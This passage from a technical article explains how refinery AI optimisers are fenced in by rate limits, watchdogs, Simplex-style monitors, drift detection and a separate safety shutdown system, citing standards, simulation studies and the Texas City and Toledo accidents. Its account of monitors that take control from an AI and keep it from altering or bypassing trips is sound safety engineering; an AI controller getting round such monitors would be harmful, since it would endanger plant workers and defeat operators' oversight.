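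If the connection fails halfway through the move, a watchdog in the DCS takes control away from the optimiser. The optimiser normally increases a counter every minute, and the watchdog acts if the counter has not changed for three minutes. Before then, a failed optimiser can move the setpoint by at most the permitted rate multiplied by the detection time, which here is 1.5°C. The counter should increase only after the optimiser completes a fresh calculation, because otherwise a small working program could keep increasing it after the model had crashed.

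The DCS now has to hand control to the fallback without making the valve jump. Most plant loops use a proportional-integral controller, which sets the valve position $u$ from the current error $x$ (setpoint minus measurement) and a term $I$ that accumulates past errors:

$$u = Kx + I$$

A standby controller may have accumulated a value of $I$ that no longer fits the valve's position. Suppose the steam valve is 45% open, $K$ is 2 and the error is 3°C, but the old $I$ is 54. The valve would jump to 60% when the controller took over. To prevent this, the DCS sets $I$ to $45 - 2 \times 3 = 39$, so that the fallback starts from the valve's actual position and moves it gradually. This is called a bumpless transfer, and it suits a lost connection, when the valve is probably in a reasonable position. In an emergency the valve may be in the wrong position, so a trip should close it immediately.

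The fallback depends on how the refinery installed the optimiser. Buenemann (2025) describes two arrangements. In one, the optimiser sends targets to an existing APC, which can return to its own targets when the optimiser drops out. In the other, the optimiser writes setpoints straight to the DCS, at sites that may never have had APC. If it drops out there, the loops hold the last accepted setpoint until an operator changes it. A setpoint that was profitable while the optimiser corrected it every minute may be too close to flooding when an operator checks it every half hour, so a site without APC should probably move to a more cautious setpoint after the handover.

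The optimiser can stay partly engaged when part of the plant is down. Buenemann advises designing large models so that an outage at one diesel column does not disengage the model for the whole diesel system. This avoids needless handovers but creates more operating modes to test. If operators could separately switch off each of the 10 variables that Linares and Spinner's optimiser moves, it would have 1,024 on/off combinations.

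The PTQ article covers only part of this chain. It mentions user-set constraints and says operators can turn the technology off, but it does not describe a rate limit, a watchdog or the handover. Big West may well have all three, since they are common in conventional control, but another refinery could not copy them from the article.

### Switching while recovery is still possible

An optimiser can pass all these checks and still steer a plant into trouble through a series of small, permitted steps. Engineers can guard against this with the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026), a paper on AI agents for engineering work, credits to Sha in 2001. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), the architecture was originally meant for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems and updating control software while the system ran.

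In this architecture, a high-performance controller that nobody has to trust normally runs the process. A monitor switches to a simpler safe controller before the process reaches a state from which the safe controller could not recover. The safe controller does not have to perform as well as the main one. As *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains, it only needs to be simple enough to verify and able to maintain or recover safety. In a refinery, for example, it could cut the feed, even if the refinery loses money for an hour.

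Consider a vessel that must stay below 80% full. At worst it fills by 2 percentage points a minute, and the safe controller needs 5 minutes to stop the rise. The level could climb 10 points in that time, so the monitor has to switch by 70%. More generally, it has to switch by

$$L_{\text{switch}} = L_{\max} - r\,(t_{\text{recover}} + t_{\text{check}}) - m$$

where $r$ is the fastest rate of filling, $t_{\text{check}}$ is the time between the monitor's checks, and $m$ is the largest amount by which the gauge could read too low. With a check every minute and a gauge that may be one point low, the 70% becomes 67%.

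The result depends heavily on the assumed worst case. If a stuck valve lets the vessel fill at 3 percentage points a minute, switching controllers at 70% allows the level to reach 85%. Engineers could assume a faster rate and switch earlier, but the vessel would lose more of its useful capacity and the optimiser would lose control more often in harmless conditions. They also need a separate rule for returning control, such as waiting until the level falls below 60%. Otherwise, control could pass back and forth between the two controllers every few minutes when the level is near the threshold.

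Simple arithmetic works for one vessel, but in a distillation column dozens of temperatures, flows and levels affect one another, so the monitor would need to calculate all the conditions the column could reach during the recovery time. This calculation, called reachability analysis, has to finish before the next decision is due. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), which applies the idea to moving vehicles, has the monitor check the controller's proposed actions as well as the current state. A refinery could do the same and reject a setpoint before it reaches the DCS.

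The hardest requirement for refineries to meet is the verified safe controller. Their usual fallback is an APC or a set of ordinary loops that engineers trust because it has run for years. That record is good evidence that the fallback works under normal conditions, but the monitor would hand over control in abnormal ones. The monitor also depends on accurate measurements. If the level gauge sticks at 60%, the monitor and both controllers will act as if there is plenty of room, even when there isn't.

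### Detecting drift

A process changes as heat exchangers foul, catalysts age and the refinery buys different crudes. A monitor can look for the resulting drift by comparing the model's predictions with what the plant does. A single large error may be noise, while a long run of small errors in the same direction suggests that the model has become wrong. One standard method, the cumulative sum, adds up the errors:

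$$S_{\text{new}} = \max(0,\ S_{\text{old}} + e - k)$$

Here $e$ is the latest prediction error, measured in standard deviations of the errors the model made when it worked well. Subtracting the allowance $k$ keeps ordinary noise from building up in the sum. With $k$ at 0.5 and an alarm at 5, a constant error of 1 adds 0.5 per sample and raises the alarm after 10 samples. A constant error of 2 raises it after 4, and one of 0.4 never does. A second sum, with the sign of $e$ reversed, detects errors in the other direction.

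Ten samples take 10 minutes for a temperature that is read every minute. But an inferential has to be compared with laboratory results, and Linares and Spinner report that for some key properties of gasoline these arrive between twice a day and once a week. Ten samples then take between five days and ten weeks. During that time, the optimiser could be relying on a wrong estimate to run the plant close to a specification limit.

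Frequent data cause the opposite problem, false alarms. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, a standard approximation gives about one false alarm per sum in 940 samples, or one every 16 hours with a reading each minute. A model with 25 controlled variables needs 50 sums, which together would produce a false alarm about every 20 minutes. To reduce false alarms, engineers would have to raise the threshold or sample less often, and either would delay detection of real drift.

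Correlated plant data make this much worse. A rainstorm that cools a column can push the model's predictions off in the same direction for half an hour. The sum then includes 30 one-minute errors from a single cause, even though the model may be fine again when the rain stops. If each minute's error carries over 90% of the previous one, the total over a long period varies about 4.4 times as much as the total of independent errors of the same size, so a threshold of 5 causes false alarms more often. Engineers can model the carry-over and monitor only the unexpected part of each error. However, this correction can partly hide a slow, real drift, which also looks like carry-over.

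The model can become inaccurate while product quality stays good. If a heat exchanger fouls, for example, a closed-loop controller may add heat to keep the product on target until no more heat is available. The model's prediction errors can reveal the fouling before product quality drops.

An alarm shows that the model and the measurements disagree, but not which of them is wrong. Imubit's Edison Tan wrote in PTQ (2026) that the company retrains its models periodically on new data. If the cause is a faulty thermometer, retraining would fit the model to the wrong readings and stop the alarm. Somebody should therefore check the instruments before retraining.

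### Safe reinforcement learning in simulation

Researchers have tried to build safety into the learned controller itself. A common approach is to look for the most profitable policy that keeps the expected total constraint violation within a limit. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) points out that this provides only a statistical guarantee, because individual violations can still occur. For example, a controller that averages one minute per batch above the maximum temperature may spend no time there in 99 batches and 100 minutes there in the hundredth.

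*Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* compared two ways of using reinforcement learning on a simulated reactor that makes a polymer. In the first, the program set the feed and cooling directly. Of 288 trained versions, 58 completed all 50 test batches within five hours each, and only two of those broke constraints in fewer than 5% of the observed states. The best broke them in 1.54% of states and was slower than a fixed recipe tuned by hand.

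In the second approach, the program chose the numbers in an operating recipe, such as temperature setpoints and controller tuning, and conventional control loops carried it out. The best versions broke no constraints in the 50 test batches and finished on average more than an hour sooner than the fixed recipe. This supports the refinery vendors' choice to place learning above conventional loops. But 50 batches without a violation are statistically compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 6%, which would be far too high for a constraint that protects against a runaway reaction.

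Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *DEPLOY-RL*, presented a method for deciding whether a finished controller is safe enough to use. The method looks for the conditions in which a controller starts to fail, then approves it, rejects it or abstains. If it abstains, a conventional controller runs the process. They tested controllers on a simulated paper mill and on Tennessee Eastman, a widely used simulation of a chemical plant. They counted a controller as unsafe if it failed in more than 5% of the test scenarios, using a score that combined constraint violations, the worst outcomes and recovery time.

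Of the controllers the method approved, 4.4% were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best alternative. Without the option to abstain, 16.4% were unsafe, which suggests that a good fallback contributed as much to safety as the search for failures did. The mathematical guarantee is looser, allowing up to a 10% chance that the method approves an unsafe controller.

Conventional controllers did badly on the same measure. Ordinary feedback controllers scored 22.3%, and a cautious form of model predictive control, the technique behind most APC, scored 11.2%. Jang and colleagues used a version of this cautious form with tighter limits as their fallback. A refinery that relies on its old controller for safety should put it through the same stress tests as the new one.

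A larger share of approved controllers were unsafe when conditions in use differed from those assumed in testing. The share rose from 4.4% to 7.2% with a 10% mismatch and to 19.4% with a 30% mismatch, although regular recalibration reduced the 19.4% to 9.2%. Correlation in the data over time raised the share to 8.2%, and treating neighbouring data as a block reduced that to 6.1%.

Jang and colleagues describe their guarantees as relative to the simulator. Their tests included noisy sensors, delays and sticking valves, which many simulations omit, but not a technician who recalibrates the wrong instrument, an operator who takes over halfway through a move, or a feed that the simulator's designers never considered. The paper recommends checking the simulator against the plant and first running the controller in shadow mode, in which it calculates outputs that nobody applies. Refinery vendors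 already do something similar when they start in advisory mode. They could use that period to publish how often the controller would have broken a limit, which the simulation studies report but the refinery accounts leave out.

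## The separate shutdown system and the limits on AI in safety functions

The rate limits, watchdogs and drift monitors around a refinery optimiser run mostly in the control system, and many of them rely on the same measurements as the optimiser. When these safeguards fail together, the safety instrumented system (SIS) has to stop the unit. Engineers normally build an SIS from fixed logic and test it against a written specification. A learned model gets its behaviour from data, which makes it much harder to show that the model will act when it should.

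### How an SIS trips a unit

In the example of the distillation column that loses its cooling water, a pressure sensor sends its reading to the SIS's logic solver, a computer designed for safety work, which compares the reading with a trip limit several times a second. When the pressure crosses the limit, the logic solver cuts the power to a small solenoid valve. This releases the air that holds the steam valve open, and a spring closes the valve. The steam normally stays off until a person resets the trip, even if the pressure has returned to normal, so the unit cannot restart before anyone has looked for the cause.

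The trip limit has to leave enough time for the sensor, logic and valve to act. Suppose the pressure can rise by 0.1 bar a second, and together they take 12 seconds to cut off the heat. The pressure then climbs another 1.2 bar after it crosses the limit. If the relief valve opens at 12 bar, a trip at 11 bar comes too late because the pressure could reach 12.2 bar, while a trip at 10.5 bar leaves 0.3 bar to spare. If an optimiser runs the column closer to 10.5 bar for profit, ordinary disturbances will reach the trip limit more often, but this calculation stays the same.

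### Separation from the DCS and the AI

If the SIS and the DCS shared a thermometer, a single fault could cause overheating and also disable the protection against it. If the thermometer stuck at a low reading, the DCS would add heat in response, and the SIS would not trip because it would be receiving the same low reading.

Even a small overlap of this kind greatly weakens the protection. A trip with one sensor fails on about 0.9% of the occasions when the unit needs it, a figure worked out below. If the unit needs the trip once in ten years, the protection fails about once in 1,100 years. If 5% of those occasions come from a fault that also disables the trip, the protection fails about once in 170 years. Even if the trip never failed for any other reason, the protection would still fail once in 200 years.

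IEC 61511, the process industry's standard for safety instrumented systems (SIS), requires designers to keep the SIS separate enough that faults in the ordinary control system cannot compromise it. A designer who wants both systems to use one sensor or valve has to show by analysis that the risk is acceptable. The standard also lets a company claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk for protection that runs in the distributed control system (DCS). Separate equipment can still share a weakness, for example if a technician calibrates both systems' thermometers against the same faulty reference.

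An AI controller belongs on the control side of this division. It should not be able to change a trip limit, or bypass or reset a trip. It can still use the SIS's measurements if data only flow out of the SIS. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the joint guidance from nine government agencies, recommends a similar arrangement for the whole plant network, in which the plant sends data out to the AI and the AI has no permanent connection back in. That works for predictions and advice. An AI that changes setpoints needs a connection into the plant network, which engineers should limit to the few DCS values the AI is supposed to change.

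### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026) lists IEC 61511 as one industry standard developed from it. Both standards require a company to identify hazards, decide how much protection each one needs, and design, test and maintain the protection to match. They express the amount of protection as a safety integrity level (SIL).

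| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour, if demands are frequent |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ |

The level applies to the whole safety function, from sensor to valve. Engineers choose it by working backwards from the accident rate they are prepared to tolerate. Suppose a column loses control of its pressure once in 10 years, and its relief valve fails one time in 100. Without an SIS, the vessel would be overpressured about once in 1,000 years. If the company will tolerate this once in 500,000 years, the SIS may fail on no more than one demand in 500, a probability of 0.002, which is SIL 2. If a new AI controller loses control of the pressure every two years instead,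 the permitted probability of failure drops to 0.0004, which is SIL 3, and the old SIS would no longer be adequate.

A controller that causes trouble more than once a year also changes which column of the table applies. The middle column covers only systems that have to act at most once a year. Above that rate, engineers use the hourly figures in the right column, because a real emergency is increasingly likely to occur before the next test finds a hidden fault. A single sensor with 0.000002 undetected dangerous failures an hour and a yearly test reaches SIL 2 in the middle column but only SIL 1 in the right column.

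The standards require more than a low calculated failure rate. At SIL 3, IEC 61511 requires a design that still works after any one component has failed. IEC 61508 requires a development process strict enough to keep out design errors, because failure rates for worn or broken parts do not include them. People independent of the designers must assess the result.

### Voting between sensors

A sensor that has failed in a dangerous way may give no sign of it until somebody tests it. If such failures happen at a constant rate $\lambda$, the probability that the sensor has failed by time $t$ after its last test is about $\lambda t$. Averaged over a test interval $T$, the probability of finding it out of action is

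$$P_{1oo1} \approx \frac{\lambda T}{2}$$

The subscript stands for one-out-of-one voting, in which a single sensor decides whether to trip. In one-out-of-two voting, either of two sensors can trip the unit, so the trip fails only if both have failed. In two-out-of-three voting, any two of three sensors have to agree. The formulas for these arrangements use $\beta$, the share of failures with a common cause that disables all the sensors at once:

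$$P_{1oo2} \approx \frac{[(1-\beta)\lambda T]^2}{3} + \frac{\beta\lambda T}{2}$$

$$P_{2oo3} \approx [(1-\beta)\lambda T]^2 + \frac{\beta\lambda T}{2}$$

The squared terms cover separate failures that happen to overlap. Three sensors form three pairs, and the failure of any pair would disable the trip, so the squared term in the last formula is three times as large. The final term treats common-cause failures as failures of a single sensor.

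With 0.000002 undetected dangerous failures an hour and a test every 8,760 hours, $\lambda T$ is 0.0175. Suppose 5% of these failures have a common cause. For the false trips in the table, suppose also that each sensor wrongly signals danger once in 20 years, 5% of those signals have a common cause, and repairs take three days.

| Voting | Average probability of failure on demand | Average time between false trips |
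|---|---|---|
| One out of one | 0.0088 | 20 years |
| One out of two | 0.00053 | about 10 years |
| Two out of three | 0.00072 | about 380 years |

A second sensor reduces missed trips by a factor of about 16 but nearly doubles false trips, because either sensor can shut the unit down by itself (one-out-of-two voting). Two-out-of-three voting misses slightly more real emergencies but almost never causes a false trip. False trips affect safety as well as profit, because each one leads to a shutdown and a restart, and Emerson reported a disproportionate number of incidents during these periods. Many plants therefore pay for the third sensor.

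If the sensors failed independently, the failure probability for one-out-of-two voting would be 0.0001. With common causes included, it is 0.00053, of which common causes account for 0.00044, or more than 80%. Adding a third identical sensor, with any one of the three able to trip the unit, would lower the probability only to about 0.00044. Replacing one of the two sensors with a different type that reduces the common-cause share to 1% would lower it to about 0.00019. Designers who already have two sensors usually gain more from making them different than from adding another of the same kind.

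A single steam valve can limit the benefit of using three sensors. If the valve has the same failure rate as one sensor, it adds 0.0088 to the 0.00072 for the three sensors and perhaps 0.0001 for the logic. The total is about 0.0096, only just inside SIL 2. Adding a second valve in the same steam line, so that either valve can stop the steam, reduces the total to about 0.0013.

The calculation also assumes that the yearly test finds every fault, but a valve that closes fully when the line is idle may not close against full flow. If the test misses 10% of faults and they remain until a major overhaul every ten years, the average for the single valve rises from 0.0088 to about 0.017, and the function falls from SIL 2 to SIL 1.

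### Copies of one model and models that differ

Suppose an engineer replaces the fixed trip logic with a neural network that recognises dangerous conditions from many measurements, and runs copies of it on three computers with two-out-of-three voting. The voting protects against one computer breaking, but if the network has learned to classify a dangerous condition as normal, all three copies will give the same wrong answer.

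If the network misses 1% of dangerous conditions and each computer fails with a probability of 0.0088, a single copy misses about 1.9% of emergencies. Three copies miss about 1.1%, and no number of copies can bring this below 1%, because they all share the network's own errors, for which the common-cause share $\beta$ is 100%. A yearly hardware test doesn't help either, since these errors have been there since training. IEC 61508 calls this a systematic failure, one that has a definite cause and will recur until somebody changes the design.

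Training different models might help. *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Bureau of Indian Standards' unchanged edition of ISO/IEC Technical Report 5469, suggests using separate teams, training data, labelling rules, hardware and sensors, and even formulating the problem in different ways. Suppose two models each miss 1% of dangerous conditions, and either can trip the unit. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.01%. If the second model also misses a fifth of the conditions that the first misses, both miss 0.2%. That is still five times better than one model, but a designer who assumed independence would have underestimated the missed conditions by a factor of 20.

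The errors are likely to overlap. Two teams may use different networks but train both on the same plant's history, which contains few real emergencies. If they add simulated emergencies, both models inherit the simulator's errors. A condition that is hard for one model to recognise, such as a slow leak that looks like a change of feed, is probably hard for the other too. Under TR 5469, a designer who relies on redundant networks should show through testing and simulation that they have no common-cause failures. To demonstrate with 95% confidence that two models together miss fewer than one emergency in 10,000, engineers would need about 30,000 independent test emergencies without a joint miss. The test emergencies would also have to resemble those the plant will face.

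If two models read the same level gauge, faulty readings like those at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005 could mislead both. Adding a pressure measurement that works on another principle guards against a stuck gauge, but not against a training gap that the models share. A design that depends on learned models therefore needs differences in both sensors and training, along with a rule for what to do when the models disagree. If either model can trip the unit, their false trips add up.

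A model's own confidence is a poor substitute for an independent check. TR 5469 warns that classifiers often fail silently and report high confidence in a wrong answer. A simple high-pressure trip alongside the model is probably a better safeguard than another network, because it is easy to test and its errors are mostly unrelated to the training data. But if the trip catches every condition that matters, the plant doesn't need the model to decide when to shut down.

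### Which uses of AI the technical report covers

TR 5469 sorts uses of AI by how directly they affect a safety function. The examples in this table apply its categories to a refinery.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Refinery example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Inside the safety system, able to make decisions automatically | Decides when to trip a column |
| A2 | Inside the safety system, unable to make decisions automatically | Diagnoses a sticking shutoff valve |
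| B1 | Used only to develop a function that can make decisions automatically | Helps to write the trip logic |
| B2 | Used only in development, with no automatic decisions | Suggests test cases |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | Changes setpoints and so the number of trips |
| D | Outside it and too well separated to affect it | Forecasts fuel sales on another network |

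A separate scale describes the technology. In Class I, engineers can develop and review the AI with existing safety standards. In Class II, those standards are only partly sufficient, but engineers can identify additional methods to cover the rest. In Class III, nobody knows a sufficient set of methods. Parts of one product can fall into different classes. Engineers can review the software library that multiplies a network's numbers like any other code, while the deep-learning model itself is more likely to be in Class II or III. For a Class III model, the report offers no acceptable route at any level from A1 to C.

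The report's example of level C is an AI technique that increases or decreases how often a safety system has to act. The valve controller at ENEOS Materials and the refinery optimisers closely fit that description, even though no vendor presents them as safety equipment. A company might argue for level D, but it would have to show that the AI's behaviour cannot affect the safety function, which is difficult for a controller whose purpose is to adjust the process.

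Levels A1 to C also permit learning only during development. TR 5469 warns that continued learning can move a model away from its tested behaviour and give too much weight to common conditions and too little to rare, critical ones. The controller at ENEOS Materials fits this rule because engineers retrain it away from the plant.

The report also covers ordinary software that confines an AI controller to a safe range. Fixed limits on the output are simple, but tight ones can remove most of the AI's advantage, and they suit a process poorly if it responds slowly. Control engineers can use a barrier function instead, which makes the limit depend on the state of the process. For a vessel that must stay below 80% full, a supervisor could require the level $L$ to satisfy

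$$\frac{dL}{dt} \le a\,(80 - L)$$

With $a$ at 0.2 per minute, the AI may fill the vessel at up to 4 percentage points a minute when it is 60% full, 2 points at 70% and 0.2 points at 79%. The level can approach 80% but never pass it, as long as the valve can always slow the filling as much as the rule requires. That condition fails if a feed valve sticks open. TR 5469 therefore treats barrier functions as a trigger for switching to a conventional controller, as in the Simplex architecture. Such a supervisor reduces the number of demands on the SIS but does not replace it.

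TR 5469 is a technical report, so it imposes no requirements, and it presents the classification as an example. A company cannot certify a controller by declaring it Class II. The report may be most useful if designers use it to write down which level and class apply, because a vendor who calls an optimiser "not safety-related" would then have to defend the claim.

### Standards still in preparation

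ISO and IEC are preparing a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, that will contain requirements. It covers AI inside a safety function, AI used to develop one, and conventional safety functions that protect equipment run by AI, which is the usual arrangement in a refinery. The project entry for Part 1 in DIN's *Artificial intelligence* says engineers should use it with existing functional safety standards, so AI will not be exempt from them. Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, will contain worked examples. It was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, so its content could change.

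The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010 and recommends against using AI to correct software faults at SIL 2 and above. For the third edition, IEC registered the final text of the hardware part on 29 May 2026 and has scheduled voting on the general part to close on 13 November. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

The revision will clarify how AI falls within the standard's scope and add a separate annex of guidance on data-driven systems. IEC has also added requirements on common-cause failures, which matter to anyone hoping to improve reliability with redundant models. However, the summary of the general part refers readers to external guidance for much of the detail on its new topics. The new edition is therefore unlikely to settle by itself whether a learned model can make a trip decision. Refiners that install AI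 controllers in the meantime have to rely on existing standards, which contain little about them.

### The joint guidance of December 2025

The nine agencies published their guidance on 3 December 2025 to fill part of this gap. It comes from the cyber security side of government. Of the six companies it thanks by name, five sell security or network products and the sixth, BP, runs refineries. CISA and the other agencies note that current AI standards are mostly written for office computing, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that industrial plants require.

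They give no numbers for the performance and safety thresholds at which a plant should return to non-AI control. A refinery could disengage an optimiser when two laboratory results in a row differ from its estimate by more than 3°F, or when the DCS has cut back more than five of its requests in an hour. The second rule would use the DCS's cutbacks, which normally go unnoticed, to measure how the AI is behaving. Either threshold is useful only if the fallback can manage the unit from whatever state the AI has left it in.

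For AI that is actively changing control logic, the agencies recommend adding points where a person must step in. A safety threshold, a reading from an alternative sensor or a change in the state of the process could trigger the intervention. For example, an optimiser might run by itself in steady operation but wait for approval before a switch to a new crude. This is more realistic than having a person approve every move. An approval still deserves only modest credit as a safeguard, because HSE assumes that an operator normally fails to take the correct action one time in ten.

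The agencies also say that adding AI to a plant "inevitably generates new failure states", and they want operators to include these in safety procedures, along with instructions for bypassing or replacing the AI. For the debutaniser optimiser, these might include calculating from measurements that stopped updating an hour ago, staying at a DCS limit all night, or going offline when the column is close to flooding. An old procedure for a failed controller covers none of these, because the ordinary controllers are all working. The operator needs to know what each state looks like on the screen and which setpoints to restore.

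Another recommendation is to compare a system's false alarms with how often the real problem occurs. Suppose a model checks a column every minute for a condition that arises once a year. If it raises a false alarm on only one check in 10,000, it produces about 53 false alarms for each real event. Operators would learn to ignore the alarms if they were only advice, and if they triggered a trip, the column would shut down about once a week. A model can therefore be 99.99% accurate on normal data and still give far too many false signals for a shutdown device. The pressure sensor in the voting example gave one in 20 years.

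The agencies' strongest advice is that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because they are unreliable and can hallucinate, meaning they invent plausible but false information. The agencies also explain elsewhere that developers usually build randomness into these models, so the same input can produce different outputs. That would make a yearly test nearly meaningless, since a correct answer during the test would not guarantee the same answer in an emergency. The advice is not a general ban on programmable logic in an SIS. The guidance defines AI broadly enough to include some conventional safety systems, but it focuses on machine learning and language models.

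The wording does not rule out a language model that summarises alarms while an operator makes the decision. The danger is less obvious in this case, because the operator formally makes the decision but may have no chance of getting it right if the summary omits the one alarm that matters. A plant that uses such a tool should keep the original alarms in view and test how operators respond when the summary is wrong.

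Unlike the EU AI Act, the guidance creates no legal duties, so a refinery can ignore all of it. In announcing the publication, NSA (2025) summarised part of it as advice to integrate AI only where clear benefits outweigh the risks. That judgement is left to the companies that will receive most of the benefits.

### Caution about active control and the case for closed loop

CISA and the other agencies want operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, but refiners and vendors have been moving toward such control. Their case is partly economic, but they also argue that it improves safety. Yokogawa claims fewer human errors, and ENEOS claims steadier operation.

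The practical argument against requiring human approval for every action is strong. The optimiser that Linares and Spinner described moves 10 variables every minute, which could require 14,400 approvals a day. No operator could consider each of them, and a person who clicks "accept" that often provides very little oversight. Conventional advanced process control has also run in closed loop for decades without approval for each move. A strict approval rule would give up most of the benefit and might not improve safety.

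Whether an operator can intervene in time depends on the speed of the process. Suppose an optimiser can raise a column's temperature by at most 0.5°C a minute, and the operator might take 20 minutes to notice a problem. The temperature could rise by 10°C in that time. If the trip limit is 30°C away, human supervision is a safeguard. If it is 8°C away, the SIS will act before the operator does, and the company should not count the operator as protection. The agencies' caution applies much more strongly to a fast, heat-releasing reactor than to a slow distillation column, though the guidance does not make this distinction.

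Data on trips would make the safety argument for closed loop much stronger, and a few years of data would be enough to show a large improvement. If a column tripped once a year on average under manual control and the AI made no difference, the chance of seeing no trips in three years would be only 5%. The controller at ENEOS Materials has run for more than four years, so the company could test Yokogawa's claim by publishing how many times the column tripped before and after January 2022.

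## Human override in two refinery accidents: Texas City and Toledo

A company that relies on an operator to override an AI controller assumes that the operator can see the true state of the plant and has time to act. The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005 and the fire at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, in 2022 can be used to check those assumptions. As far as anyone has reported, neither accident involved an AI controller. But in both, operators had the authority to stop the process, and the records show roughly what they could see and when they acted.

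The records come from the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but does not regulate companies.

### Texas City: a full tower that seemed to be emptying

On 23 March 2005, operators at the Texas City refinery were restarting a 170-foot distillation tower after maintenance. According to the CSB's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), they pumped flammable liquid into it for more than three hours without letting any out. The tower overflowed, liquid shot out of a vent stack that had no flare, and the vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

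The tower's level transmitter covered only a 5-foot span near the bottom. CSB later calculated the actual level.

| Time | Level on the operator's screen | Actual level |
|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 8.65 feet | 67 feet |
| 11:50 a.m. | 8.4 feet | 98 feet |
| 12:42 p.m. | 8 feet | 140 feet |
| 1:04 p.m. | 7.9 feet | 158 feet |

The transmitter measured the buoyant force on a weight hanging in the liquid. Once the liquid covered the weight, a further rise in level did not change the reading, but heating made the liquid less dense, which probably lowered the reading. The operator expected the reading to fall because, in his experience, the level dropped as the tower warmed up.

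He had no working instrument that could show him his mistake. One high-level alarm had sounded at 3:09 a.m., before his shift, and stayed on all day, so it gave him no new information. A separate alarm should have sounded at 7.9 feet but never did, and he took its silence as confirmation that the level had dropped. The sight glass, a window for checking the level by eye, had been too dirty to read for years. Staff had reported the faulty transmitter before the startup, but supervisors postponed the repair because there was no time for it in the maintenance schedule.

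The flow readings did indicate that the tower was filling. At 10:10 a.m. they showed 20,000 barrels a day entering and 4,100 leaving. The outlet valve was shut, so the second figure was false, but even with that error the readings implied a gain of about 660 barrels an hour while the tower's level appeared to fall. The two flows were on different screens, and the control system did not calculate the balance. HSE had recommended such a calculation after a 1994 explosion at Texaco's Milford Haven refinery, where operators had also pumped liquid into a column for hours with the outlet closed.

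When the pressure rose at 12:41 p.m., the crew blamed overheating. They reduced the heat and opened the outlet, and by 1:04 p.m. more liquid was leaving the tower than entering it. However, the hot outflow passed through a heat exchanger that warmed the incoming feed. The tower's contents heated up quickly, expanded and spilled over the top at about 1:14 p.m. Opening the outlet that morning would have prevented the accident, but by early afternoon it contributed to the overflow.

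The first relief valve opened about six minutes before the explosion. In that time the crew cut the heat, opened the outlet fully and started a pump, but they did not stop the feed.

### Toledo: a day of upsets

The operators at Toledo had better measurements than those at Texas City, but more was going wrong at once. According to the CSB's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024), the trouble began almost 24 hours before the fire, in a drum that separates water from naphtha, a light, flammable liquid. The refinery had recently replaced the drum's water gauge. Water now began to spill into the naphtha when the gauge read 69% instead of 100%, and nobody had told the operators about the change.

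Water spilled over that night and upset the units downstream. The next morning, 20 September 2022, a relief valve shook its piping so hard that a drain pipe broke off at 8:12 a.m. Operators shut down one unit and bypassed another, the coker gas plant. The main crude oil tower kept running, but it could now send its naphtha to only one place.

The tower exceeded its pressure limit 11 times during the day shift, and its high-pressure alarm sounded for about eight hours. Between 3 and 4 p.m., managers discussed shutting the unit down or putting it into circulation, in which oil goes round without fresh feed, but decided against both. One of them summarised the meeting in an email but never sent it, and the night shift took over at about 4:30 p.m. without the advice it contained.

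Soon afterwards, an operator in the control room cut off the light crude, about a third of the feed, to reduce the naphtha. An automatic control then sped up a heavy-crude pump to keep the total feed constant. The tower's feed suddenly became heavier, and its temperatures rose. At about 5:40 p.m. the level in the naphtha drum jumped from 47% to 89% within five minutes.

To keep liquid out of a compressor, the operators opened a valve that sent naphtha to the bypassed gas plant. They didn't know that the day shift had closed the outlet at the bottom of that plant's tower. The tower filled, and at about 6:09 p.m. naphtha overflowed into a drum that normally held fuel gas for the furnaces. Workers went to drain the drum, believing it contained a water-based solution. Two of them, the brothers Ben and Max Morrissey, released liquid onto the ground. Its vapour ignited at 6:46 p.m., and the fire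 killed both brothers.

### The decisions open to the operators

The first good opportunity to limit the damage at Toledo came at 7:48 a.m., when outside operators asked to bypass the heat exchanger next to the shaking valve. The refinery coordinator agreed at 7:55, but a leak had started at 7:54 and nobody could reach the bypass. The CSB concluded that acting at the first leak might have saved the pipe.

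Intervening at the managers' meeting would have been much easier, because nobody had to identify a fault within minutes. If the crude unit had been in circulation by the evening, the operators would have had no surge of naphtha to divert. At 5:40 p.m. they could still have accepted the loss of the compressor, though that would have shut down another unit. Once naphtha reached the fuel gas drum, they had to find and close the valve feeding it.

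In 2019, when a nearly identical overflow reached the same drum, operators closed the valve before any liquid got to the furnaces. The refinery added no automatic protection against a repeat, so in 2022 it again depended on somebody making the right diagnosis quickly.

Toledo refinery policy gave every worker the right to stop unsafe work, and some operators told the CSB that they felt able to use it. But one of them had seen that evening's trouble as a "normal upset". The larger obstacle was that people did not recognise when to stop. At ENEOS Materials, by contrast, operators rang a colleague to ask whether they could switch off the AI.

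### What an AI controller would have received

CSB did not consider AI in either investigation, so the answer has to be inferred from the instruments.

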